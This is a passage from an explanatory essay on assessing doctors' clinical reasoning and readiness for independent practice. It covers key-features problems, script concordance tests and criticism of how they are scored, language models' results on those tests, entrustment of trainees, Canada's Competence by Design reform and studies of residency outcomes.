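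A candidate who writes "appendicitis, kidney stone, food poisoning" loses the credit for the first decision, however well they would have managed appendicitis. The limit on the number of answers stops candidates from ordering every test on the list. Asking about allergies would be sensible in real life but earns no credit, so the test avoids the fault Hodges and colleagues found in OSCE checklists, which rewarded asking more questions.

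The committee still needs an answer it can defend. The diagnosis in this case is uncertain at first, but experts would largely agree on how to handle that uncertainty. A case where good doctors would disagree about what to do makes a poor key-features problem.

Research up to 2017 generally supports the claim that key-features problems measure decision-making, at every level from students to practising doctors. There is less evidence about the consequences of using them. McNamara (2023) developed a key-features exam to measure whether online training improves doctors' decisions about early diagnosis of cerebral palsy. Doctors can diagnose the condition before a child is six months old, but in rich countries the diagnosis typically comes between 12 and 24 months. In a pilot, acceptance of the exam's cases as authentic was 90%. The validity argument also includes an extrapolation step, from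 exam scores to the age at which children actually get a diagnosis. For that step, McNamara argues only that a correlation with population registers is plausible.

### The script concordance test

The script concordance test is meant for cases where experts disagree. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) sets out the underlying theory that experienced clinicians store knowledge in "scripts", networks that link an illness to its usual signs and to the options for dealing with it. When a patient arrives with a lump in the neck, the relevant scripts come to mind, and the doctor checks each new fact against them. The test samples those small judgments one at a time.

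For each question, the candidate reads a short case and then a hypothesis ("if you were thinking of..."), receives a new fact ("and then you were to find..."), and rates the fact's effect on the hypothesis from −2 to +2. Zero means that the fact makes no difference, not "I don't know". Fournier and colleagues point out that it takes experience to say confidently that a finding is irrelevant.

Questions can also be about tests and treatments. In one of Fournier and colleagues' examples, an elderly patient may have a blood clot in the lung and has a history of slightly poor kidney function. A CT scan could confirm or rule out the clot, but the contrast dye might damage the kidneys. The candidate has to weigh the benefit of a diagnosis against the risk to the kidneys.

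Scoring starts with a panel of experienced doctors, who take the test individually under the same conditions as the candidates. The credit for an answer is:

credit = number of panellists who chose the answer ÷ number who chose the most popular answer

Take an invented question about a 23-year-old with asthma who has been breathless for a day. The hypothesis is a collapsed lung, and the new fact is a sharp pain on one side of her chest when she breathes in. Ten panellists answer as follows:

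| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |

A candidate's test score is the average credit across all questions, expressed as a percentage. The ten panellists would average 0.77 on this question, so even experts would average only about 77% on a test of similar questions.

Fournier and colleagues report that questions with some variation in the panel's answers detect differences in experience better than questions on which everyone agrees, but that very wide disagreement is just noise. They still recommend including a few consensus questions to check knowledge of well-established solutions.

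The wording of the scale also needs care. The suggested labels for a diagnosis question include "more likely" for +1 and "very likely" for +2, but "more likely" describes a change in the candidate's estimate, while "very likely" describes the final estimate. A candidate who already thought a collapsed lung was very likely, and became slightly more confident after learning the new fact, could reasonably choose either.

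### Reliability and experience

Fournier and colleagues say that a one-hour script concordance test with 20 cases and 60 questions reaches a Cronbach's alpha above 0.75. Alpha estimates reliability from how consistently candidates perform across the questions in a single sitting. The Leeds OSCE needed roughly three hours per candidate to reach about the same figure. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising a script concordance test's alpha from 0.75 to 0.90 would take three times as many questions, or about three hours.

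For high-stakes exams, Fournier and colleagues recommend a panel of at least 15 people, since panels of fewer than 10 increase error and panels of more than 20 add little benefit. They say panellists are easy to recruit because the questions resemble their everyday work and they don't need to prepare. It might be harder to find 15 panellists for questions about AI test results.

*Construct validity of script concordance testing* compared groups ranging from novices to experienced clinicians and found that scores rose with experience, although it recommends larger studies that follow the same people over time. This is consistent with the test measuring judgment that doctors acquire in practice, but experienced doctors may also score higher partly because experienced doctors wrote the answer key. Doctors who trained in similar hospitals may share bad habits, and the test would reward those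 along with good judgment.

The score is also hard for a student to learn from. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* lists the difficulty of giving clear, helpful feedback as a limitation. A student who is told that six out of ten doctors chose +1 does not learn why they did unless somebody has asked the panel for reasons.

### The case against the scoring

By 2013, reviews had suggested that the script concordance test might soon be ready for high-stakes use. But Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that nobody should use its standard scoring method. Bordage had helped to invent the key-features format.

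The first objection was that the scoring key contains logical inconsistencies. If five panellists think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely (+1) and five think it makes the diagnosis less likely (−1), both answers earn full credit even though they contradict each other, and a candidate who answers 0 gets nothing. Yet at least half of the panel has misjudged the finding's actual effect on the probability of the disease.

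Lineberry and colleagues also thought the claims about reliability were premature. Alpha does not include error from the choice of panel or from the same people answering differently on another day. A candidate's score can change with the panel's answers even if the candidate's own answers stay the same. In the asthma example, if two of the six panellists who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, 0 would have earned full credit and +1 would have earned 0.8.

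The third problem was that candidates could exploit the scale, because answers at its ends earn less credit on average than those near the middle. Suppose a second question mirrors the first, with six panellists choosing −1, three choosing 0 and one choosing −2. A candidate who gets both directions right but answers too strongly, with +2 and −2, scores 17%, while one who answers 0 twice without reading either case scores 50%. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed results from a real test and found that examinees could have raised their scores greatly by never using the extremes. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees.

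Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) replied in the test's defence that scoring was "not a black and white issue", and Lineberry and colleagues answered in 2014 that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence. Proponents can also point out that the test was never supposed to certify a doctor by itself. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, describe it as a measure of one specific facet of clinical reasoning, the interpretation of medical information under uncertainty.

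Later data weakened the third objection without removing it. The test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed had a panel of only eight. When other researchers tried the same strategy on three tests with panels of at least 15, answering 0 throughout gave scores between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average of real examinees. The strategy no longer beat most examinees, but on two of the three tests it would have cleared a pass mark set two standard deviations below the average. The researchers found no sign that any real examinee had used it. But examinees at every level tended to avoid the extremes, so the scoring may reward a common habit.

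Exam writers can reduce the problem by including more questions with extreme answers and limiting the share where 0 is the most popular answer. On one of the three tests, that share had to fall below about 7%. But the test is useful partly because it checks whether people can spot an irrelevant fact, so removing questions where the answer is 0 makes it less useful, even though it also makes it harder to game.

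Another option is to drop partial credit. In *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods applied to the script concordance test*, Bland, Kreiter and Gordon (2005) scored a kidney medicine test in five ways, three of which accepted only a single best answer. They found few differences in how well the methods performed. If that holds more generally, partial credit adds complexity without measuring candidates much better. Dropping it would not solve the problem of a divided panel, because somebody would still have to choose the best answer.

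For these reasons, the script concordance test is better suited to teaching than to certification. Key-features problems are easier to defend to a candidate who fails, because the committee can say which decision was wrong and why.

### What happened when language models took the test

Language models do very well on multiple-choice medical exams, and researchers have used script concordance questions to test whether they can also revise a judgment. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 questions from 10 sets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared four models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). GPT-4o did best, at 63.6%.

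The published version covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. All of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

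The models chose the ends of the scale too often, especially those trained to reason step by step. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, about 30% of the questions contained a fact that should not have changed the hypothesis, and the models treated such facts as significant about 90% of the time. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent improvements to AI reasoning had made the overconfidence worse. However, o3, which had the top score, is also a reasoning model.

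Lineberry and colleagues' criticism complicates these results. The scoring penalises anyone, human or machine, who favours strong answers, and a model that always answered 0 would have got full credit on many of the questions that the real models found hardest. Some of the gap between models and doctors may therefore come from how they use the five-point scale, but probably not all of it, because a model that answers +1 when a fact is irrelevant has misjudged the case. Rescoring the answers with only three options (less likely, unchanged, more likely) would help to separate misjudgments from differences in using the scale. A different kind of test also suggests that the weakness is real. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing.

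Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, changed both the questions and the scoring. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real patient notes. The evidence in each case builds up from step to step, whereas Fournier and colleagues recommend keeping questions independent. Two physicians scored every step, giving exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled disagreements. In the asthma example, two panellists picked at random would agree less often, 40% of the time.

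Mehandru and colleagues then measured agreement between a model and the physicians' consensus with a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement is penalized in proportion to its distance on the scale, so the penalty for answering +2 when the physicians said +1 is a quarter of the penalty for answering +2 when they said −2. A model that always answered 0 would get a kappa of 0, because it would agree with the physicians no more than chance predicts. This removes the reward for always choosing the middle answer. However, the answer key depends on three people, far fewer than the 15 recommended for high-stakes exams, and a minority view that might have been right earns no special credit.

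Language models could also help to write the test. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance Tests* describes using them to produce questions and to stand in for the expert panel, which would save specialists much of the time they now spend on it. Using models to write questions seems reasonable if doctors check them. Replacing the panel is riskier, because if the models share the overconfidence that McCoy and colleagues found, students would earn marks for reading too much into irrelevant facts.

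## Entrusting trainees with defined tasks

Exams and written cases show how candidates handle patients whom somebody else has chosen. In hospitals, supervisors decide many times a day whether a trainee may treat a real patient without a senior doctor in the room. They have always made this decision, mostly without writing anything down. Entrustment makes it explicit and lets it count towards a doctor's qualification, which brings assessment up to the "does" level of Miller's pyramid.

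### From lists of competencies to units of work

Olle ten Cate, a medical educator in Utrecht, introduced the entrustable professional activity in 2005. Training bodies had by then drawn up lists of competencies that every doctor should have, such as communication and professionalism. Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017), in *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, explain that ten Cate was responding to concerns about these lists' adverse effects. Trainers found the competencies hard to assess, and critics objected that being a good doctor is more than the sum of these competencies.

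A competency describes a person's ability, whereas an EPA describes work. *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* gives communicating respectfully with patients as an example of an ability, and managing a critically ill patient as an example of an activity. Of the two, a supervisor can sensibly hand over only the management of the patient.

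A training body usually writes an EPA by filling in a template with eight headings. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* (Jenkins, Mash and colleagues, 2023) sets out this template. The entries below illustrate it for lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to collect fluid from around the spinal cord.

| Heading | Illustrative entry |
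|---|---|
| Title | Performing a lumbar puncture in an adult |
| What it includes and excludes | Includes deciding whether the patient needs one, consent, the procedure and aftercare. Excludes children and patients with a bleeding disorder |
| Risks if done badly | Bleeding, infection, a missed case of meningitis |
| Link to national standards | Clinical practice; professional and ethical behaviour |
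| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | When not to do it, sterile technique, explaining it to the patient, practice on a model |
| Evidence for the decision | Observed procedures, a discussion of a case, comments from nurses, a record of complications |
| Level of entrustment to reach | Unsupervised by the end of training |
| Expiry | Reassess after a year without performing one |

The title of an entrustable professional activity should describe the work, not how well someone does it. *Developing Entrustable Professional Activities for Chemical Pathology registrars in South Africa* recommends a title of about ten words with a suitable verb and no adverbs about proficiency, so "competently performing a lumbar puncture" would be wrong. Entrustment has an expiry date because people lose skills they don't use. In South African family medicine, though, it usually lasts for the rest of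 the training programme, according to *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa*.

The hardest choice is how large to make each unit. American family medicine has 76 EPAs and Canadian family medicine has 35. Jenkins and colleagues began with specific clinical skills and moved towards larger units, such as managing a primary care clinic or a list of operations at a district hospital. Several assessors have to observe every EPA, which makes a long list unworkable, so Jenkins and colleagues aim for 30 to 40 over four years. But larger units hide more weaknesses. Because of case specificity, a trainee who runs most of a clinic well may still be weak with confused elderly patients. Jenkins and colleagues accept that nobody can check every condition. They want evidence that a trainee can be trusted with new problems of the same general kind. This is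 a prediction, so it is harder to verify than a list of skills.

### One trainee and one task

Jenkins and colleagues use a scale with five supervision levels:

1. The trainee may only observe.
2. The trainee may do the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may do it with a supervisor readily available but not present.
4. The trainee may do it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

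A resident who has never done a lumbar puncture might start at level 1, where she watches and the supervisor asks her why this patient needs the test and what would have made it dangerous. At level 2 she holds the needle while the supervisor stands beside her. If she aims too far to one side, the supervisor corrects her before she goes further.

At level 3 the supervisor is down the corridor. The resident hits bone twice, stops and telephones. The supervisor comes in, repositions the patient and lets her finish. By level 4 she does the procedure at night, and nobody comes to check. She can still ask a colleague for help, but she must realise for herself that she needs it.

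The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, when the supervisor stops watching. The supervisor can then no longer see mistakes as they happen and has to rely on the result, the notes and what the resident reports. Some schools divide this stage further for medical students, with a supervisor double-checking all of a student's findings at first and only the key ones later.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that residents reach level 2 by the end of the first year, level 3 by the end of the second and level 4 by the end of the programme. Each level applies to one activity, so the same resident could be at level 4 for lumbar puncture and level 2 for putting in a chest drain.

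### Decisions on a shift and decisions by a committee

Researchers call a supervisor's decision during a shift about whether a particular trainee can see a particular patient an ad hoc entrustment decision. Holzhausen and colleagues describe a supervisor who might let a senior student take a history alone from a 29-year-old with a cough, but would have to reconsider if the patient were 49 and also had chest pain. They borrow a model of trust from organizational psychology in which people rely on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. A more dangerous case can therefore change the decision even if the supervisor's opinion of the student stays the same.

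A supervisor may also hand an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is available. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that in hospitals with too few supervisors, trainees may have to work more independently than any formal assessment has authorized. A record that a resident worked alone may therefore reflect staffing more than the resident's ability.

A summative entrustment decision formally grants a trainee autonomy for future work. In *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) compare it to a licence restricted to a single entrustable professional activity (EPA). A team usually makes the decision, using evidence from many occasions and several supervisors. This evidence can come from direct observation, long-term monitoring, structured conversations with the trainee and the results of the care provided.

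Suppose six supervisors have watched the resident perform lumbar punctures, and the committee has granted her level 4. One night a patient who takes blood thinners needs the procedure, and the senior doctor on duty decides to stay in the room. The resident keeps her level 4, because the doctor's decision was about one risky patient. More importantly for certification, one supervisor's decision to let her work alone on a quiet afternoon doesn't show that she is ready to do so every night. The supervisor can reverse that decision the next day, but a qualification is much harder to withdraw.

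### Trusting someone nobody is watching

Kleijer and colleagues describe trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone who cannot be fully monitored or controlled. A trainee's skill is therefore only part of what the supervisor has to judge. Jenkins and colleagues list five features that make a trainee trustworthy, which ten Cate and others had proposed earlier:

- Capability means being able to do the task in a variety of settings and in a reasonable time.
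- Reliability means behaving consistently and conscientiously.
- Integrity includes telling the truth and acting in the patient's interest.
- Humility means knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes.
- Agency means acting when something needs doing, even if it is not strictly one's own job.

Humility can matter more than a small difference in skill. In a hypothetical example, one resident can safely complete 95 of 100 lumbar punctures without help. She recognises four of the five that are beyond her and calls a supervisor, which leaves one patient in danger. Another resident can safely complete 98 but never calls, which leaves two patients in danger. The first resident is safer to leave alone, even though an exam of technique would rank the second higher.

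Integrity matters for a similar reason. If the supervisor asks by phone whether the patient's blood clots normally, and the resident hasn't looked at the result, the patient's safety may depend on whether the resident admits it. Kleijer and colleagues point out that humility and agency can conflict, since supervisors want trainees who act without prompting but also ask for help.

Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018), in *When to trust our learners?*, asked teachers in Utrecht what they would need to know before letting a learner work without direct supervision. Eight medical teachers discussed lumbar puncture and nine veterinary teachers discussed a caesarean section in a cow. Together they raised 21 considerations, including how the learner handles complications, whether the learner behaves predictably and what other supervisors think. One medical teacher described a "call when panic" rule,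 meaning that learners should know when to call a supervisor.

Each teacher then ranked five considerations, giving five points to the most important and one to the least. The medical teachers gave the most points, 31, to knowing when a patient needs the procedure. Consistent behaviour came next with 22, then seeing the learner do the task with 19. The learner's opinion of whether they could manage alone got one point from the medical teachers and nine from the veterinary teachers. The group was small and came from one university, but the rankings suggest that even teachers who mention humility may give it little weight when they have to choose.

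Exams test these qualities poorly because candidates know that an examiner is watching and that the station will end in ten minutes. Nurses and other colleagues who work with a trainee for months can see things that an examiner can't. This is probably the best argument for basing certification partly on supervised work.

### Do the ratings reflect skill?

Basehore, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, analysed 4,217 forms on 353 third-year medical students. Preceptors, the doctors who taught the students on their placements, rated each student's skills on a six-point scale and stated how much supervision the student would need for the same activities with the next patient. The analysis included only preceptors who had directly observed the student.

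When averaged across all of a student's placements, entrustment and skill ratings had correlations from 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the activity. Within a single placement, the correlations varied more, from 0.39 for written notes in obstetrics and gynaecology to 0.75 for choosing and interpreting tests in family medicine. Averages over more forms contain less random error, which probably explains part of the difference.

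The same preceptor gave both ratings on the same form, so these strong correlations may reflect preceptors who liked a student and marked everything high. The study therefore shows that preceptors were fairly consistent with themselves, but it doesn't show that their trust matched an independent measure of skill. The middle of the entrustment scale was also imprecise. Of the students they would trust to write notes if someone double-checked everything, preceptors rated 55.5% as competent or nearly so and 41.4% as advanced or nearly so.

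Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, compared entrustment with performance in a simulation for 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants at five American hospitals. All worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. Each participant managed two simulated patients alone. One had bleeding around the brain and went into septic shock, and the other had a head injury and developed dangerous pressure in the skull. A rater scored videos of the sessions against a checklist of 43 actions.

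Physicians rated how much supervision each participant needed. For 17 participants, a supervising nurse practitioner or physician assistant also rated this.

| | Physician supervisors | Nurse practitioner or physician assistant supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants rated | 28 | 17 |
| Correlation with checklist score | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| Correlation with months of experience | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The physicians' ratings correlated moderately with performance, while the other supervisors' ratings did not correlate with it. Both correlations are uncertain because there were so few participants. Rough 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes run from 0.25 to 0.78 for the physicians and from −0.50 to 0.47 for the others. The intervals overlap, so it would be rash to conclude that physicians are better judges.

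There are two further reasons for caution. First, the people who scored the videos had also made entrustment ratings, so their existing opinions may have influenced the checklist scores. Second, Cronbach's alpha across the entrustment ratings was 0.987, which means that somebody rated highly for one activity was nearly always rated highly for the rest. That is more uniform than case specificity would suggest. The supervisors may have formed one general impression of each colleague and applied it to every activity, even though EPAs are supposed to separate one task from another. However, the physicians did make some distinctions. Their median rating for airway management was 3, compared with 4 from the participants themselves and 5 from the other supervisors.

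### Disagreement between raters

Kleijer and colleagues report that in large collections of workplace ratings, differences between supervisors often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between trainees do. Training the supervisors reduces this effect somewhat but does not remove it.

Kleijer and colleagues think some of the disagreement is legitimate. One supervisor may have watched the resident with a calm patient and another with a frightened one, and both may be right about what they saw. They call a judgment biased when it rests on something irrelevant, such as the trainee's appearance or gossip. In one experiment they cite, OSCE examiners had a score based on several credible sources but changed it after hearing an extra anecdote about the candidate. The distinction is reasonable, but a committee can't use their model to tell whether a particular low rating reflects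 insight or prejudice, so its best protection is to collect judgments from many people.

How many observations it needs depends on who makes them. Suppose ratings have a variance of 100, of which 20 comes from real differences between trainees, 40 from differences between supervisors, and 40 from the patient and the occasion. These numbers are invented, but they fit the finding that supervisors often account for more variation than trainees. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.20. With 16 ratings, each on a different patient, reliability depends heavily on the number of supervisors:

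| Source of the 16 ratings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.32 |
| Four supervisors, four ratings each | 0.62 |
| Sixteen supervisors, one rating each | 0.80 |

Even a hundred ratings from the same supervisor would reach only 0.33. A rule that simply requires 16 observations could therefore produce very good or very poor evidence. Finding enough supervisors is hard, so Jenkins and colleagues suggest adding senior nurses, other specialists and even patients as assessors.

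Govaerts (2017), in *Trust, entrustment decisions and a few things we shouldn't forget*, argues that time spent on a task does not by itself produce expertise, in assessment or in patient care, so experienced supervisors are not necessarily good assessors. She thinks they need long-term coaching and feedback on their judgments, not just a single training session.

### Gender and ratings

Adding more supervisors will not remove a prejudice that all of them share. In *Association of Gender With Learner Assessment in Graduate Medical Education*, Klein, Ufere and colleagues (2020) examined 3,600 assessments of 703 internal medicine residents by 605 faculty members at six American programmes. The faculty members rated competencies rather than making entrustment decisions, but they did so after working with the residents on hospital wards.

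In the first year, men and women received similar scores. In the second year, women scored higher than men in all six competencies, and the difference was statistically significant in four. In the third year, men scored higher in all six, with statistically significant differences in five. The third-year gap was 0.15 standard deviations for patient care and 0.23 for medical knowledge. Male and female faculty both tended to rate third-year men higher.

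The timing is worrying because residents approach independent practice in their third year. If the same pattern affected entrustment, women could have to wait longer for autonomy than equally capable men. But Klein and colleagues compared different residents in each year, so the third-year group may have been unusual. Its women had entered with lower average exam percentiles than its men (61 against 71). The analysis adjusted for this, but it can't establish how much of the gap was bias because it had no independent measure of how well the residents treated patients.

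### Reluctance to fail

Supervisors are also reluctant to give trainees bad ratings, a problem medical educators call "failure to fail". A low rating takes time to justify, may lead to an appeal, and can sour relations with someone the supervisor will work beside for months. This may partly explain why Toronto's surgical supervisors rated even the weaker residents so highly.

Entrustment scales ought to make it easier for supervisors to be honest. Writing that a first-year resident still needs someone in the room describes the supervision needed and need not feel like a verdict on the resident. However, the pressure to rate generously returns if a programme counts only the observations that went well, because choosing a low level then means the resident must find another occasion and another willing supervisor. Residents can also wait until a task has gone smoothly before asking for a form,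 which would leave the committee with a flattering sample.

### Canada's large test

Canada's Competence by Design, launched in 2017, applied these ideas nationally. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which certifies specialists, designed it to replace a system based largely on time served. It did not include family medicine, which has a separate college. *Competency-Based Medical Education at Scale* reports that the reform covered 67 specialties and subspecialties, 17 universities and over 1,000 training programmes. About 13,000 trainees were enrolled when the reform began.

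Each specialty wrote its own EPAs and assigned them to stages of training. Obstetrics and gynaecology, for instance, switched in 2019 to a five-year programme with 36 EPAs, as *Comparison of OBGYN postgraduate curricula and assessment methods* describes. Residents ask supervisors to observe them and to complete a short electronic form. A competence committee reviews the forms and other evidence, then decides who moves to the next stage. The plan was for supervisors to watch residents more often and coach them on the spot, and for residents to progress when they were ready.

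Programme directors were mostly positive. The Royal College's *CBD Pulse Check Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that 74% of the 88 programmes that completed its survey agreed that implementation was going well, and 96% had a competence committee that regularly reviewed residents' progress. Hall, Oswald and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Competence by Design as a Large System Change Initiative* that 70% of responding directors thought implementation was going well in 2022.

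Residents were much less satisfied. The Royal College's *Resident Pulse Check Executive Summary* describes a survey that the College ran with the national residents' association in autumn 2021. Only 37% of respondents thought the reform was going well in their programme. Just 15% of eligible residents took part, and the survey did not cover Quebec, so the true figure could be quite different. Unhappy residents may have been more likely to answer, while directors were judging a system they were responsible for running.

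Hall and colleagues, whose team included Royal College staff, reported benefits such as more coaching and better-informed decisions about progress, but also found that some programmes had simply added the new requirements to their old training. The strongest complaints concerned EPA forms. Residents were "chasing" successful assessments from reluctant supervisors, and some assessment had become box-ticking. Hall and colleagues thought the most worrying result might be harm to residents' wellbeing. *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* found that residents sought the forms mainly because their programme required them, and described gaming the system to maximize their scores.

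Committees did not always work as intended either. Hall and colleagues cite research in which every programme had a competence committee, but most committees spent their meetings mainly on struggling trainees and did little to help everyone else improve. This approach may still catch dangerous trainees, but it does not provide the individual coaching that supporters of the reform had promised.

### Did supervisors watch?

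*Canada promised to watch its doctors train*, a 2026 Healthy Debate article by the gastroenterologist Samir Grover, was harsher. Grover argued that the structure of the reform was in place but the observation was not. He wrote that supervisors formally observed fewer than 10 of his thousands of patient encounters during his own residency, and he thought this remained true for many residents.

Grover does not say when he trained, so his experience may predate the reform. He also has an interest in the solution he proposes, since his hospital is building AI tools that would record and assess trainees. His explanation is still plausible. Supervisors often cover several jobs at once and have time to review a resident's work but not to watch it. Govaerts warned in 2017 that hospitals' drive for efficiency conflicts with direct observation.

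Published evidence supports a milder version of the charge. In the residents' survey, about 46% appear to have rated direct observation as well established in their programme, compared with 69% for competence committees. In one emergency medicine programme, 19 residents collected 1,070 EPA assessments in four and a half months from December 2019, or roughly three a week each. They recorded the type of observation for 798 of these, and 546 were direct. This comes to about 29 directly observed tasks per resident in less than five months, nearly three times the number that Grover remembers from his whole residency.

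Emergency departments may be unusually favourable to direct observation, because supervisors and residents work close together, and the residents recorded the observations themselves. Still, the claim that Canada never watched its doctors train is too strong. The surveys covered how well programmes had implemented direct observation, not how many encounters supervisors saw. In that emergency programme, almost a third of the assessments with a recorded type relied on indirect observation, where a supervisor might judge a resident from a case presentation or written notes. Whether that is a problem depends on the task. Notes can show that a resident chose a sensible treatment, but they are poor evidence of how the resident examined the patient.

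### What Canada changed

The Royal College acknowledged in 2023 that the reform had caused "several unintended negative impacts". Its *Commitment to action statement on enhanced flexibility for CBD program implementation* gave programmes more freedom to adapt the rules, and three national meetings followed. The resulting plan, which the College's council approved in June 2024, kept the basic design.

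Residents must still show competence in every EPA to become certified, but the Royal College's *CBD Adaptations Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) states that the recommended numbers of observations are guidelines. Competence committees can choose a different number for each EPA and each resident, and accreditation surveyors do not audit these numbers. Committees may also combine direct observation with indirect evidence, although they cannot rely solely on periodic summary reports. Specialties are to review how many EPAs and observations they need, which the College expected to take several years.

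The Royal College also wanted to move some of the work from residents to supervisors. Under its plan, programmes would track whether supervisors complete forms on time, encourage them to start assessments themselves, and make more use of forms with only written comments. The College also proposes separate periods for assessment and feedback, so that residents can get advice without every conversation going on their record.

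Greater flexibility makes sense because the value of an observation depends so much on who makes it. A committee may learn more from ten thoughtful comments by ten supervisors than from 30 hurried ticks by two. But a committee can also use that flexibility to accept less evidence when its supervisors are busy, and outsiders would struggle to notice because nobody audits the counts. By early 2023, when Hall and colleagues wrote their evaluation, nobody had completed a study of whether Competence by Design produced better doctors.

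## Apprenticeship and graduated autonomy

Supervisors make entrustment decisions during residency, an apprenticeship that lasts several years. Doctors have trained this way for generations, so researchers can use decades of patient records to study how graduates perform.

### From supervision to independence

In American teaching hospitals, a first-year trainee (an intern) and a more senior resident usually care for each patient together, and an attending physician supervises both. Chan (2016), in *Informational Frictions and Practice Variation*, studied such teams at a large academic hospital. An algorithm there assigns new patients to the trainees on call, so they can't pick the interesting cases or avoid the difficult ones. Over several years they see far more cases than any exam could include, which is valuable because skill with one case transfers poorly to the next.

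Trainees also find out what happened to their patients. An intern who starts an antibiotic in the evening can see the next morning whether the fever has come down, and the attending physician may ask why she chose that drug. Surgeons discuss deaths and complications at regular meetings. But at Chan's hospital, trainees generally changed rotations every two weeks and handed over all their patients, so an intern could easily never hear that her diagnosis was wrong.

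Trainee doctors gain independence in steps, some of which happen at a fixed time. After a year, an intern becomes a resident, usually with two interns to supervise and twice as many patients. Chan used this change of role to measure how much a trainee's own habits affect care. A difference of one standard deviation in spending between trainees corresponded to a cost difference of about 20% among interns at the end of their first year and about 70% among new residents. Their skills can't have changed that much overnight, so most of the increase probably came from their greater influence over decisions. The interns already differed from one another, but working under someone more senior had hidden those differences.

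The attending physician remains accountable for the patient throughout and may be sued over a resident's mistake. This protects patients by giving the attending a strong reason to watch weak trainees closely, but it also gives the attending a reason to hold back a resident who is ready. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) suggests that the first barrier to autonomy in surgery may be the legal rules on how much freedom an attending surgeon can give.

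### What finishing residency certifies

An apprenticeship can teach a great deal without providing much evidence of competence. *Relationship of procedural numbers with meaningful procedural autonomy in general surgery residents* (2018) explains that the assessment of US surgeons includes minimum numbers of procedures. A log can show that a resident took part in 50 operations, but not who made the difficult decisions or whether the resident's performance improved.

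Finishing is also weak evidence of a trainee's ability if nearly everyone finishes. Five years of data from Chan's hospital show no unplanned attrition between years of residency. The hospital may have chosen its trainees well, but completing the programme could not separate the stronger ones from the weaker. Certification therefore depends heavily on exams. Lazar and colleagues report that the body that accredits US residency programmes relies heavily on how many graduates pass their specialty board exams at the first attempt, although surgical educators know that passing does not make someone ready to practise.

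Differences between doctors' results can persist long after residency. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, followed 1,864 new obstetricians in Florida and New York through about two million deliveries. They adjusted each doctor's complication rate for the mothers' characteristics and compared it with the average for established obstetricians. Rates improved by about 0.18 percentage points with each year of practice. But doctors who were in the best quarter in their first year still did significantly better 15 years later than those who had been in the worst. In their model, starting in the best quarter rather than the worst made a difference of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for having 17 years of experience rather than one.

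An individual doctor's first-year results are still an imprecise guide to later ones. Complication rates in consecutive years correlated at only 0.42 to 0.49. First-year results, volume and experience together explained less than a tenth of the variation in annual performance, with first-year results accounting for about 80% of the explained variation. A doctor's results also depend on the hospital. When Epstein and colleagues included each doctor's first hospital in the analysis, it accounted for 58% to 76% of the explained variation and first-year results for only 2% to 11%. They could not fully separate the hospital's effect from the doctor's skill, because better doctors may get jobs at better hospitals.

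### Where a doctor trained

Asch and colleagues examined whether some residency programmes produce obstetricians with better results. They used records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007, by 4,124 obstetricians who had trained at 107 programmes. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) describes how they sorted the programmes into five groups by the complication rates of their graduates' patients. After adjustment, women had a 10.3% risk of a major complication with a graduate of the best group and 13.6% with a graduate of the worst, a difference of about one complication in every 30 deliveries.

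Programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication also tended to have low rates of others, which makes it less likely that the ranking was just noise. The size of the gap is less certain. The study ranked programmes by complications and then compared complications between the top and the bottom, which can exaggerate differences because some programmes reach the extremes by luck. With an average of about 39 obstetricians per programme, a few unusually good or bad doctors could affect a programme's position.

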